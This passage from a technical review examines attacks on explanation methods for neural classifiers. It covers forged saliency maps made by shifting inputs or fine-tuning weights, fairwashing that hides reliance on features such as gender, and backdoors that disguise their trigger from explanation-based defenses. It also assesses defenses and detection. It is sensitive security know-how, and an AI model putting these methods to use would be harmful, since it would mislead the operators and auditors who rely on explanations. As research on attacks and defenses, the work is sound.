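| Dombrowski and colleagues | Yes | No | 500 to 4,000 |
| Kindermans and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the first layer's constants | 1 |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, replaces weights with random ones | Not an attack |

All four works use the weights, so that part of the charge is correct. But only two of them change the model, and the other two are the ones with many steps, so none combines all three requirements. Dombrowski and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that the first two methods, unlike theirs, modify the network.

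### A cat in the explanation of a digit

Kindermans and colleagues start from a harmless choice that every developer makes about how to encode the brightness of a pixel. Some encode it from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 0. The second encoding subtracts 1 from every value in the first, and a network can compensate for this exactly. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant called the bias. If every input shifts by $m$, changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift, and the network's predictions stay the same.

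For example, a unit with a weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an input of 0.5 has an output of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. After a shift of −1, the input is −0.5 and the new bias is 3, so the output is still 2. The simple gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input changes from 1 to −1, even though the two networks do the same thing.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that was right 98.3% of the time in either encoding. The simple gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient × input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave the same explanation when the baseline was a black image, which shifts along with the data, but not when the baseline was fixed at zero.

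They then turned the effect into a targeted attack. To make gradient × input return a chosen map $r_t$ for an image $x$, they shift every input by

$$m = \frac{r_t}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

where the division applies to each pixel separately. The shifted image is then $r_t$ divided by the gradient, and multiplying it by the gradient gives $r_t$. For a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, a target score of 0.4 requires a shift of 0.4/2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The new value is 0.2, and 0.2 × 2 is indeed 0.4. With a hand-drawn cat as the target, the explanation of a digit visibly showed a cat. So did LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, although the formula was not designed for them.

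This attack takes a single calculation, which avoids the objection about many steps, but it is still open to the objection about modifying the model. Without the new biases, the shift would also disturb the prediction. The attacker therefore has to control both the model and the way it receives its data, which fits a developer or supplier better than an outsider.

The shift is also clearly visible. Kindermans and colleagues limited it to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 so that the digit remained recognizable, but that is about 76 of 255 brightness units, almost ten times the limit in the truck attack. They concede that a person would notice the cat, and worry more about sound and text, where nobody can check an explanation at a glance. Normalizing the data to remove the shift would protect many of the methods.

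They also wanted to establish a requirement for explanation methods that they call input invariance, which means that a change to the data that makes no difference to the model shouldn't change the explanation. A method that fails this requirement can mislead users even without an attack, because two developers with equivalent networks could get different explanations just by encoding their data differently.

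### Random weights as a test

Adebayo and colleagues give researchers a check on explanation methods, and distinguish this aim from the work of Ghorbani and colleagues and of Kindermans and colleagues, which they describe as attacks. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compare the explanations before and after. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. An explanation that doesn't change is useless for finding faults in the model.

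Adebayo and colleagues' work doesn't belong on a list of impractical attacks, because it is a test in which a changed explanation is the desired result rather than the damage. Random weights also destroy the network's accuracy, while an attack of the kind Pesce and colleagues propose must preserve the prediction. Anyone who runs the test has full access to the model because it is their own.

The simple gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers of the network were random. A second test gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorize them, and the guided backpropagation maps for that network still highlighted plausible parts of a digit. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture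 without using a model.

Tamam and colleagues ranked guided backpropagation as the method most robust to AttaXAI. But a map that mostly traces edges would be hard to attack simply because small changes to the pixels leave the edges in place. An operator who chose an explanation method only for its resistance to attack could end up with one that reveals little about the model.

Integrated gradients fell in between. On a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. The rank correlation stayed high for the scores' absolute values but dropped to about zero when signs were included. eXIAA's measure also counts a reversed sign as a change, so it could show a large change for integrated gradients while the visible outline stays much the same.

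### The missing black-box attacks

Before eXIAA, AttaXAI worked from a system's probabilities and explanations alone, yet Pesce and colleagues contrast eXIAA with "previous methods" by saying it needs no access to the model. They neither discuss nor cite AttaXAI, although it is covered in the survey by Baniecki and Biecek, to which they refer readers for related work. The attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac on security data is even older. Williams and colleagues acknowledge recent black-box attacks on several explanation methods, and criticize them instead for needing many queries.

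A narrower version of the charge would have been accurate, namely that earlier attacks on explanation maps generally needed either the model's weights or many queries. eXIAA needs neither, but its goal is more modest, since it only tries to change the map, while AttaXAI tries to produce a chosen one. The least demanding way to change the map is to add random noise, which requires no queries, probabilities, explanation or labeled images.

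## Attacks that change the model's weights

An attacker who can edit a network's weights can retrain it to give false explanations for all pictures, instead of altering each picture whose explanation they want to change. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that fine-tuning is enough for this and reduces the network's accuracy only slightly.

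### Training a network to mislead

They took three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and continued their training with a loss of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty that grows as the explanations depart from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The attacker follows the gradient with respect to the weights $w$, not the pixels. Heo and colleagues tried four penalties:

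- Location fooling penalizes the squared distance between the map and a fixed mask. Their mask was a frame around the edge of the picture, so the map should highlight the border whatever the picture shows.
- Top-$k$ fooling penalizes any relevance left on the pixels that the original network's map ranked highest.
- Center-mass fooling pushes the center of relevance away from its original position, as Ghorbani and colleagues did by changing pixels.
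- Active fooling swaps the explanations of two classes.

For the swap, they made 1,300 composite pictures that each contained both an African elephant and a fire truck, and kept 200 of them for testing. With $w_0$ for the original weights and $I_c(x; w)$ for the explanation of class $c$, the penalty for one picture is, up to a constant factor,

$$\|I_{c_1}(x; w) - I_{c_2}(x; w_0)\|^2 + \|I_{c_2}(x; w) - I_{c_1}(x; w_0)\|^2$$

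If the training works, the map for "African elephant" highlights the fire truck and vice versa. The classification loss still uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the researchers consider essential for keeping the model accurate.

They trained against either LRP or Grad-CAM, and drew the LRP maps at a late layer of the network, where the maps are as coarse as Grad-CAM's. They set a success threshold for each type of fooling by looking at which maps seemed convincingly altered, so the success rates depend partly on their judgment. The first three types worked on more than half of 10,000 validation images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, fooling type and explanation method. The exception was location fooling of LRP on DenseNet121, which worked on 27% of the images.

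The swap worked less reliably. On VGG19, training against LRP swapped about 95% of the maps for both classes, while training against Grad-CAM swapped 70% of the fire truck maps but only 1% of the elephant maps. On ResNet50, training against Grad-CAM swapped 76% and 88% of the maps for the two classes, and training against LRP swapped about a third. On DenseNet121 the swap almost always failed, although Heo and colleagues suspect that their threshold was too strict there.

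### The price in accuracy

Across the 24 manipulated networks, accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The smallest loss was 0.2 points and the largest was 3.1, for a ResNet50 that dropped from 76.1% to 73.0%. Someone who knew the original network's published accuracy could notice a loss of 3 points but would be unlikely to notice one of 0.2. Heo and colleagues don't report how often the manipulated and original networks gave the same answer to the same image, which is a stricter test than comparing accuracy.

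They also argue that the swap doesn't harm the two swapped classes in particular. This mostly holds, but VGG19 trained against LRP recognized only 39 of 50 fire trucks, down from 47 before the training.

A changed explanation could be correct if the manipulated network relied on different parts of the image. To check, the researchers disturbed parts of the validation images in order of relevance and recorded how fast the prediction score fell. When the original network's maps set the order, the score fell almost equally fast in both networks. When the manipulated network's own maps set the order, its score fell more slowly than with a random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on the same parts of the image, and its maps pointed to parts that mattered less than random ones. The researchers ran this check on only one of the 24 networks, a DenseNet121 with top-$k$ fooling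 of Grad-CAM.

### Explanation methods not trained against

An operator may use a different explanation method from the one the attacker trained against. The table gives the success rate of location fooling for each method.

| Network | Trained against | LRP | Grad-CAM | Simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 88% | 1% | 67% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 6% | 89% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 83% | 42% | 81% |
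| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 27% | 36% | 88% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0% | 82% | 92% |

Training against LRP often affected the simple gradient too, and sometimes Grad-CAM, while training against Grad-CAM mostly affected only Grad-CAM. The other two passive types show the same asymmetry, which Heo and colleagues do not explain. They also give no rate for the unaltered network, whose maps might already have passed the threshold, so the high rates for the simple gradient on DenseNet121 are hard to interpret.

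SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Making VGG19 produce convincingly false SmoothGrad maps lowered its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five most probable) by about 10 points. None of the 24 networks lost more than 1.6 points. By contrast, an adversarially trained ResNet50 was still vulnerable to location fooling of Grad-CAM.

### Two models that agree on all the data

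Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why a network can keep its answers and still change its explanations. Suppose a model has two input features, and $x_2 = x_1$ in all the data. Compare the models

$$f(x) = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every data point, so $f$ and $g$ agree on the data for any $c$. But the gradient of $f$ is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of $g$ is $(1-c,\, c)$. At $c = 1$, all the attribution has moved from the first feature to the second.

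The data points all lie on a diagonal line, so they determine how fast the output changes along that line but not across it. The gradient includes both rates. Because $f$ and $g$ agree on every data point, distinguishing them requires a test at a point outside the data, such as (1, 3), where $f$ returns 1 and $g$, with $c = 1$, returns 3.

Images leave far more room for this, because realistic pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a surface (a manifold) with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$. They prove that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target explanation, another classifier exists that agrees with the original everywhere on the surface and whose explanation $h$ satisfies

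$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(h_i - h^t_i)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

where $h^t$ is the target and all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof chooses the slopes freely in the $D - d$ directions that lead off the surface, so the explanation matches the target exactly there. In the other $d$ directions, each squared error is at most 1, so the sum is at most $d$.

In the two-feature example, the bound is 1/2. For small images of handwritten digits or clothing, Anders and colleagues used a surface of 30 dimensions in a space of 784, which leaves 96% of the directions free and gives a bound of 0.038. That still permits a typical error of 0.2 per score, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a convincing forgery. It also proves only that a suitable function exists. A given network may be unable to represent that function, and training may not find it.

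### From a loan model to a picture of "42"

An attack on a linear model requires no training. In a simplified loan example, Anders and colleagues start with a model that gives the applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They add a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 × income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, adding any multiple of this difference to the model leaves its decisions unchanged. Adding 1,000 times the difference changes the gradient to (0.9, 400.1, −1000) and reduces gender's share of the relevance from 90% to less than 0.1%.

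Such a large weight would be risky with real data, where a deduction or a rounding error breaks the exact relation. If a tax figure were off by 0.001 on the scale the model uses, the score would shift by 1, more than half the 1.8-point gap between a man and a woman with the same income. A weight of 10 would reduce that shift to 0.01 and still leave gender with only 6% of the relevance.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues fine-tune a copy $\tilde g$ of the original network $g$ on

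$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma\sum_{i}\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

The first term trains the copy to match the original's outputs, even when they are wrong, whereas Heo and colleagues trained only for correct labels. The target map for every image was shaped like the number 42. The tests covered the simple gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

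The manipulated maps reached an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, including on test images. A single manipulated network could show the "42" under all three gradient-based methods. Accuracy changed by about 0.2% according to the paper's text, which fits the results on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points from an original 92.5%. This suggests that agreement with the original model is harder to preserve on more varied images. The experiments did not include ImageNet.

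### Projecting the explanation onto the data

If the forged part of a gradient points away from the data, an operator can remove it. Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part that runs along the data surface, using a projection matrix $P$. In the two-feature example, the data run in the direction $(1, 1)$, and

$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = P\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

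The projection of $(1-c,\, c)$ is also (0.5, 0.5), so no choice of $c$ helps the attacker. In the loan example, the honest and doctored models both project to about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again gets 88% of the relevance.

For images, the operator must first estimate the direction of the surface at each picture. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional plane through the picture's nearest neighbors in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbors looked too different for this, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it, and derived the directions from those. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe doing this for datasets like ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

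The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to forge the projected maps directly. These forgeries matched the target considerably less closely than forgeries of ordinary maps did, even with more than twice the weight on the explanation term. Projection also made the maps less noisy. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) likewise finds that the part of an explanation along the data surface has visible structure and the rest does not.

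However, the projected explanation can't show which of two correlated features a model uses. With $c = 1$, the model $g$ uses only the second feature and $f$ only the first, but both get (0.5, 0.5).

The guarantee also requires the two models to agree exactly on the data, but a fine-tuned network doesn't exactly match the original. Adding $0.01\sin(100x_1)$ to $f$ changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. The first score of the projected gradient can then be anything from 0 to 1 instead of 0.5. An attacker who accepts small changes in the output could therefore still forge projected maps, at least in principle.

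### One training run for all inputs

Model manipulation requires more access than any attack on the input. The attacker must read the weights, change them and get the changed model deployed. The attacker also needs suitable training images and must know or guess the explanation method.

An attacker who can change the weights needs only one training run. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) repeated the location attack with a slightly different frame, which took one pass over the training data, or about five hours per network on a single graphics card. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At the 1,500 iterations per picture that Dombrowski and colleagues used for most methods, that many passes through a network would forge the maps of only about 850 pictures. A manipulated network produces false maps for as long as it is in use, even for pictures the attacker never sees,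 and the attacker needs no steps or queries for each input.

Changing the weights is less flexible than altering individual pictures, where the attacker can choose a plausible false map for each one. A manipulated network follows a rule fixed in advance, unless the attacker plants a trigger that switches the false maps on. A user who saw a frame or a "42" on every map would soon suspect a fault. Top-$k$ and center-mass fooling are less conspicuous because their maps still vary from picture to picture.

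### Newer networks and detection

Piland and colleagues tested the attack on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. On 5,000 images, they measured the mean squared difference between each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM's maps changed by 0.11 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, about as much as on DenseNet-121, so the newer design offered no extra protection. They don't report the networks' ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, and they didn't test a vision transformer.

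Their proposed defense starts from the fact that Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a single class's raw score, while a classifier converts its raw scores to probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 8 and 6. A network could therefore add the same quantity $q(x)$ to every class's score without changing its probabilities for any input. Unlike $g$ in the two-feature example, this change would also pass tests on inputs away from the data, but it would add the gradient of $q$ to the gradient Grad-CAM uses.

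DiffGradCAM instead uses the class's score minus a summary of the other scores, so $q$ cancels out. The version that subtracts the mean of the other scores gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM on unaltered networks. The table shows how much the maps changed under attack; lower is better for the operator. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that weights each position in a channel separately.

| Explanation method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
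|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Subtracting the mean helped a lot on the three older networks but not on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Grad-CAM++ did about as well without the subtraction, so the cancellation can't be the only source of protection. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once and compared all the methods on it. They did not train a network to forge DiffGradCAM maps, so their claim that the method is "not susceptible" to this kind of attack goes beyond the evidence.

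In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no in-depth work on detecting models manipulated in this way. They considered it an open question whether existing methods for cleaning a suspicious model would remove a manipulation that leaves its predictions unchanged. Heo and colleagues had tried a simple check, adding random noise to the weights, but accuracy fell in much the same way for the original and manipulated networks.

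Checking accuracy alone is a poor way to detect these attacks. In another experiment, Piland and colleagues trained networks to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones. Some networks learned to match maps based on human annotations, and others learned to match the misleading frame. Those trained on the frame were right 97.7% of the time and the others 97.2%. The training procedure was the same for both, which illustrates Noppel and Wressnegger's concern that developers who train a network to produce sensible-looking maps may accidentally forge its explanations.

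*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports more success with AXE, a quality score that was always higher for the correct explanation than for the manipulated ones. But the test used Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, not networks fine-tuned to produce false maps. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that no detection strategy can rule out such deception in general.

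An operator can test the explanation method instead of the model, to see how easily an attacker could fool it. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes resistance to weight manipulation in a catalogue of such tests. The randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues doesn't measure this resistance. Grad-CAM passed that test, but Heo and colleagues could still make it highlight the border of almost any picture.

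## Attacks planted through a supplied model or its training data

Some attackers can access a model only before its operator deploys it, for example because they train it for a customer or contribute training data. They can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger.

The fine-tuned networks of Heo and colleagues had no trigger and gave false maps for most pictures. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained networks whose labels and maps stay normal until a trigger appears. Earlier researchers had used a trigger to forge explanations, but Noppel and colleagues say they were the first to control the label and the explanation together.

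### Training the backdoor

The attacker starts with an ordinary trained classifier and a set of images, and adds the trigger to half of the images used for fine-tuning. For every image, the attacker decides which label $y$ and which explanation $r_x$ the network should give, and then fine-tunes it on

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y) + \lambda\, D\bigl(I(x),\, r_x\bigr)$$

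The loss has one term that penalizes wrong labels and another for the explanation, as in the loss of Heo and colleagues. Here $D$ is the distance between the network's current explanation $I(x)$ and the desired one. The attacker replaces ReLU with softplus during training and switches back afterwards, as in attacks on pixels.

For images without the trigger, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original network's map, so the training preserves both. For images with the trigger, the choice depends on the attacker's aim:

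- In a prediction-preserving attack, $y$ stays correct and $r_x$ is a fixed shape, such as a square.
- In a dual attack, which Noppel and colleagues call a "red herring", $y$ is wrong and $r_x$ points somewhere harmless or is a meaningless pattern.
- In an explanation-preserving attack, or "full disguise", $y$ is wrong but $r_x$ is the original network's map for the image without the trigger.

Full disguise keeps the explanation map from revealing a backdoor's trigger. With an ordinary backdoor, if a small patch makes a network label a dog "automobile", the map tends to highlight the patch because the patch is the reason for the label. An analyst can then find the trigger by looking at the map.

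### Results with and without the trigger

Noppel and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet20 with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a 4×4-pixel white square with a black border, covering 1.6% of the image. They attacked the simple gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights the network's channels by relevance scores from LRP. The table gives the results from the revised paper, *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023). The last column is the mean squared error between the map for a triggered image and the attacker's target.

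| Attack | Explanation method | Accuracy without trigger | Label with trigger | Error of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, map of a square | Simple gradient | 91.7% | 81.6% correct | 0.120 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 89.3% correct | 0.043 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% correct | 0.057 |
| Wrong label, map of a square | Simple gradient | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.031 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.029 |
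| | Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 100% "automobile" | 0.029 |
| Wrong label, original map | Simple gradient | 91.6% | 100% "automobile" | 0.612 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 99.9% "automobile" | 0.113 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% "automobile" | 0.121 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point, a drop that a customer who received only the finished network could not notice. Changing the label was easier than keeping it. When the attacker tried to forge only the map, accuracy on triggered images dropped by about 3 points for the two CAM methods and by 10 for the simple gradient.

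These errors are easier to interpret than AttaXAI's because Noppel and colleagues rescaled each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean squared error between two such maps with correlation $\rho$ is $2(1-\rho)$, so unrelated maps would have an error of 2. A blank map would have an error of 1. Grad-CAM's error of 0.113 under full disguise corresponds to a correlation of 0.94, and its error of 0.043 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

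The conversion isn't exact for the simple gradient, where the researchers rescaled the three color channels separately and kept the largest value at each pixel. Full disguise clearly worked less well with this method, although they judged that the maps still looked very similar. The simple gradient's maps for images without the trigger also changed noticeably, with errors of 0.39 to 0.60, versus 0.04 to 0.11 for the other two methods. Someone who had the original network could see this change.

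A single network can hold several backdoors. Noppel and colleagues trained one network to respond to four colored symbols, each of which produced an explanation map showing the matching shape. The trigger can also be faint random noise blended over the whole image instead of a patch. When they used such noise in the 2022 version, full disguise of Grad-CAM still produced the wrong label 99.8% of the time.

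They repeated the experiments with the square trigger on German traffic signs. The original network classified 98.4% of signs correctly, and the manipulated ones 95.9% to 98.5%. In the attacks that changed the label, the trigger made the networks classify at least 99.9% of the other signs as a 30 km/h speed limit.

Both datasets contain small images, of 32×32 and 40×40 pixels. Noppel and colleagues consider CIFAR-10 a hard test because small images tolerate less manipulation, but they didn't test on ImageNet. A trigger that covered the same share of a 224×224 image would measure 28×28 pixels.

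### Malware with ten extra web addresses

Noppel and colleagues also attacked a detector for malicious Android apps, trained on 2014 apps from the DREBIN dataset and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector uses features such as an app's permissions and the web addresses in its code. The trigger was the ten addresses rarest in the training data. An attacker can add addresses to an app without affecting what it does, and the addresses don't have to exist, because the detector never runs the app.

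When the trigger was present, the manipulated detector labeled every malicious app harmless. The explanation, based on the simple gradient, listed the ten most relevant features, as many as an analyst could easily check. On average, 99.9% of these were features the attacker had chosen, the ten most common in harmless apps. Keeping the original explanation would make no sense here, because a "harmless" label next to a list of malware features would look suspicious.

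Without the trigger, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.679 to 0.672, and 88% of the ten most relevant features stayed the same. But its recall rose from 70% to 81% and its precision fell from 66% to 57%. These figures imply that the manipulated model favors the malicious label, although Noppel and colleagues say it favors the harmless one. For every 100 malicious apps, the original detector raised about 106 alarms, 36 of them false, and the manipulated one raised about 141, 60 of them false. A customer who knew how many alarms to expect might notice the increase.

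### Full access once, then a single step

Planting the backdoor and using it require very different access. To plant it, the attacker must have complete control of the training, hold the weights and the training images, and know the operator's explanation method. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning set would hold 50,000 ordinary and 50,000 triggered images. The researchers allowed up to 100 passes over it, which means showing the model up to 10 million images, counting repeats. Their code is public, so an attacker wouldn't have to write it.

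To trigger the backdoor on CIFAR-10, the attacker overwrites 16 pixels with the same values in every image. This takes a single step, requires no gradients, queries or copy of the weights, and works on images the attacker has never seen. Someone other than the person who trained the network can add the trigger, and the backdoor can remain unused for as long as the model is in service.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into the input. This is easy for someone who writes the malware that the detector will examine, but harder for someone who wants to alter another person's X-ray. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, gives the example of a manipulated sensor that adds the trigger on command. The trigger must also survive any processing the operator applies to the input. Noppel and colleagues made sure it survived their own preprocessing,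 but they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive further fine-tuning by the customer.

### Makrut, an attack on LIME

LIME needs only a model's answers, but it can still be attacked by manipulating the model's weights. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents such an attack, called Makrut. It exploits the gap between the label, which people usually act on, and the probabilities behind it.

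Two models can give the same answers but have very different LIME explanations. Suppose the first gives "yes" a probability of 99% when feature A is present and 1% when it is absent, regardless of feature B. If LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of A and B, A gets a coefficient of 0.98 and B gets 0. Suppose the second gives "yes" a probability of 99% with both features, 51% with only A, 49% with only B and 1% with neither. Both models answer "yes" only when A is present, but for the second model, A's coefficient is 0.50 and B's is 0.48.

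Hegde and colleagues use Makrut for three purposes. One version makes the explanations uninformative for the whole model. Another hides the features that decide an unfair model's predictions, so the model still relies on them but LIME attributes the predictions to others. A third plants a backdoor that produces a chosen explanation when the trigger is present.

The attacker has to change the model but not the explanation software. Hegde and colleagues stress that users can't rely on LIME even if they can verify that every answer came from the model in question. Such a check would expose a company that draws its explanations from a different, better-behaved model, but it wouldn't expose Makrut.

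### Is poisoned training data enough?

Attackers can plant ordinary backdoors by contributing training data, which takes less access than controlling the training. Explanations are harder to manipulate this way, because ordinary training has no loss term for them and the attacker can influence them only indirectly, through the images and their labels. Noppel still considers the relevance of data poisoning to attacks on explanations an open question.

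He cites one early attack, published by Zhang, Gao and Su in 2021, which surrounds a chosen input with poisoned training examples to change the explanation for that input. He says the attack is resource-intensive and affects only a few inputs.

Noppel also reports a more ambitious experiment, from a recent master's thesis, that tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor through the data alone. It used a technique called gradient alignment. The attacker makes small changes $\delta$ to the training images so that the victim's ordinary training moves the weights in the direction the attacker wants. In outline, the attacker solves

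$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\Bigl(\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(x+\delta),\;\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{attack}(x)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{attack}$ is a loss that includes the explanation, like the one for the backdoor. If the cosine were 1, a small training step on the harmless-looking images would have the same direction as a step on the attacker's own loss.

The attack worked in some settings, but it took a lot of computation. The attacker had to optimize each batch of images for about 100 steps, so a single pass through a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, in batches of 32, would take about 156,000 steps. The attacker also had to alter every image in the training set, whereas someone who uploads pictures to a public collection controls only a small part of it.

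The attack was also fragile. It failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card or a different batch order, and it was much less effective if the images were randomly altered during training, as is common. The attacker would therefore have to predict the victim's training run almost exactly, which someone who only supplies data could hardly do.

Noppel's thesis also proposes a composite attack that uses poisoned data only to plant an ordinary backdoor, which changes the label. The attacker later forges the explanation by altering each input individually. This attack does not require control of the training, but it loses the main convenience of an explanation-aware backdoor, where one fixed pattern changes both the label and the explanation.

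Some developers make an attack easier by training a network to match human annotations, as Piland and colleagues did with iris images. Noppel points out that these annotations are a new target for poisoning. An attacker who could falsify them would directly supply the $r_x$ in the backdoor's loss, and the developer's own training would fit the network to it.

Data can also matter after training. Baniecki and Biecek include data poisoning in their survey of attacks, and partial dependence plots among the explanation methods. Such a plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For a model $f$ with two features, its height at the value $v$ of the first feature is

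$$\mathrm{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i2})$$

where the average runs over the $n$ rows of some dataset. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the average of $x_2$. Someone who changes that average from 1 to −1 turns a rising line into a falling one without touching the model. This takes write access to the data behind the plot, but no influence on the training.

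### Defenses that use explanations

SentiNet, a defense against ordinary backdoors, uses Grad-CAM to find the trigger. It cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights in a suspicious image and pastes it onto images known to be clean. If the pasted region changes the network's predictions for most of them, it probably contains a trigger. The operator needs access to the network's internals to run Grad-CAM, as well as a set of verified clean images. Noppel and colleagues used 2,000 such images in their tests.

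At SentiNet's standard setting, the highlighted region overlapped with the trigger by 71% for an ordinary backdoor, but by less than 1% for a fully disguised one. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images with over 99% accuracy for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 65% for the disguised one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Februus, a related defense, removes the region that the explanation highlights and fills the gap with a generative network. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoors still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 7 points. Both defenses fail against disguised backdoors because they rely on an explanation that the attacker has manipulated.

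### Checking with another explanation method

An operator could compare several explanation methods. The table shows the forged map's error when the operator uses a method other than the one the attacker trained against. The attacker wanted the map to show a square, and a blank map would have an error of about 1.

| Map drawn by | Trained against simple gradient | Trained against Grad-CAM | Trained against Relevance-CAM | Trained against all three |
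|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.120 | 2.315 | 2.310 | 0.050 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.517 | 0.043 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.613 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

The forgery partly carried over between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which both use the network's late layers, but not between either of these and the simple gradient. An attacker who trained against all three methods fooled all three. In that test, the network correctly labeled only 80% of images with the trigger, compared with 91% of images without it.

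Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't know which explanation method the operator will use, and that training against every possible one would probably take too much computing. These obstacles protect an operator who chooses the method independently, but not a customer who buys the model and the explanation software from the same supplier.

### Noise, smoothing and a look at the weights

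An operator can try to destroy the trigger by adding random noise to the input, which requires no access to the model's internals, but enough noise to disable the backdoor would also ruin the classifier. Accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor's success rate began to fall only at 2.5.

Applying SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image raised the error of a forged simple-gradient map by only 0.112. When the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training, the error for the square fell to 0.011, and accuracy on clean images was about 90%.

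An operator may be able to detect the attack from the network's weights. In the 2022 version of their paper, Noppel and colleagues found that their backdoors changed the weights considerably more than ordinary backdoors did, though they caution that this doesn't guarantee detection. The operator would also need the original network for comparison. If the supplier had started from a public network, the operator could download it, but fine-tuning without a backdoor changes the weights too.

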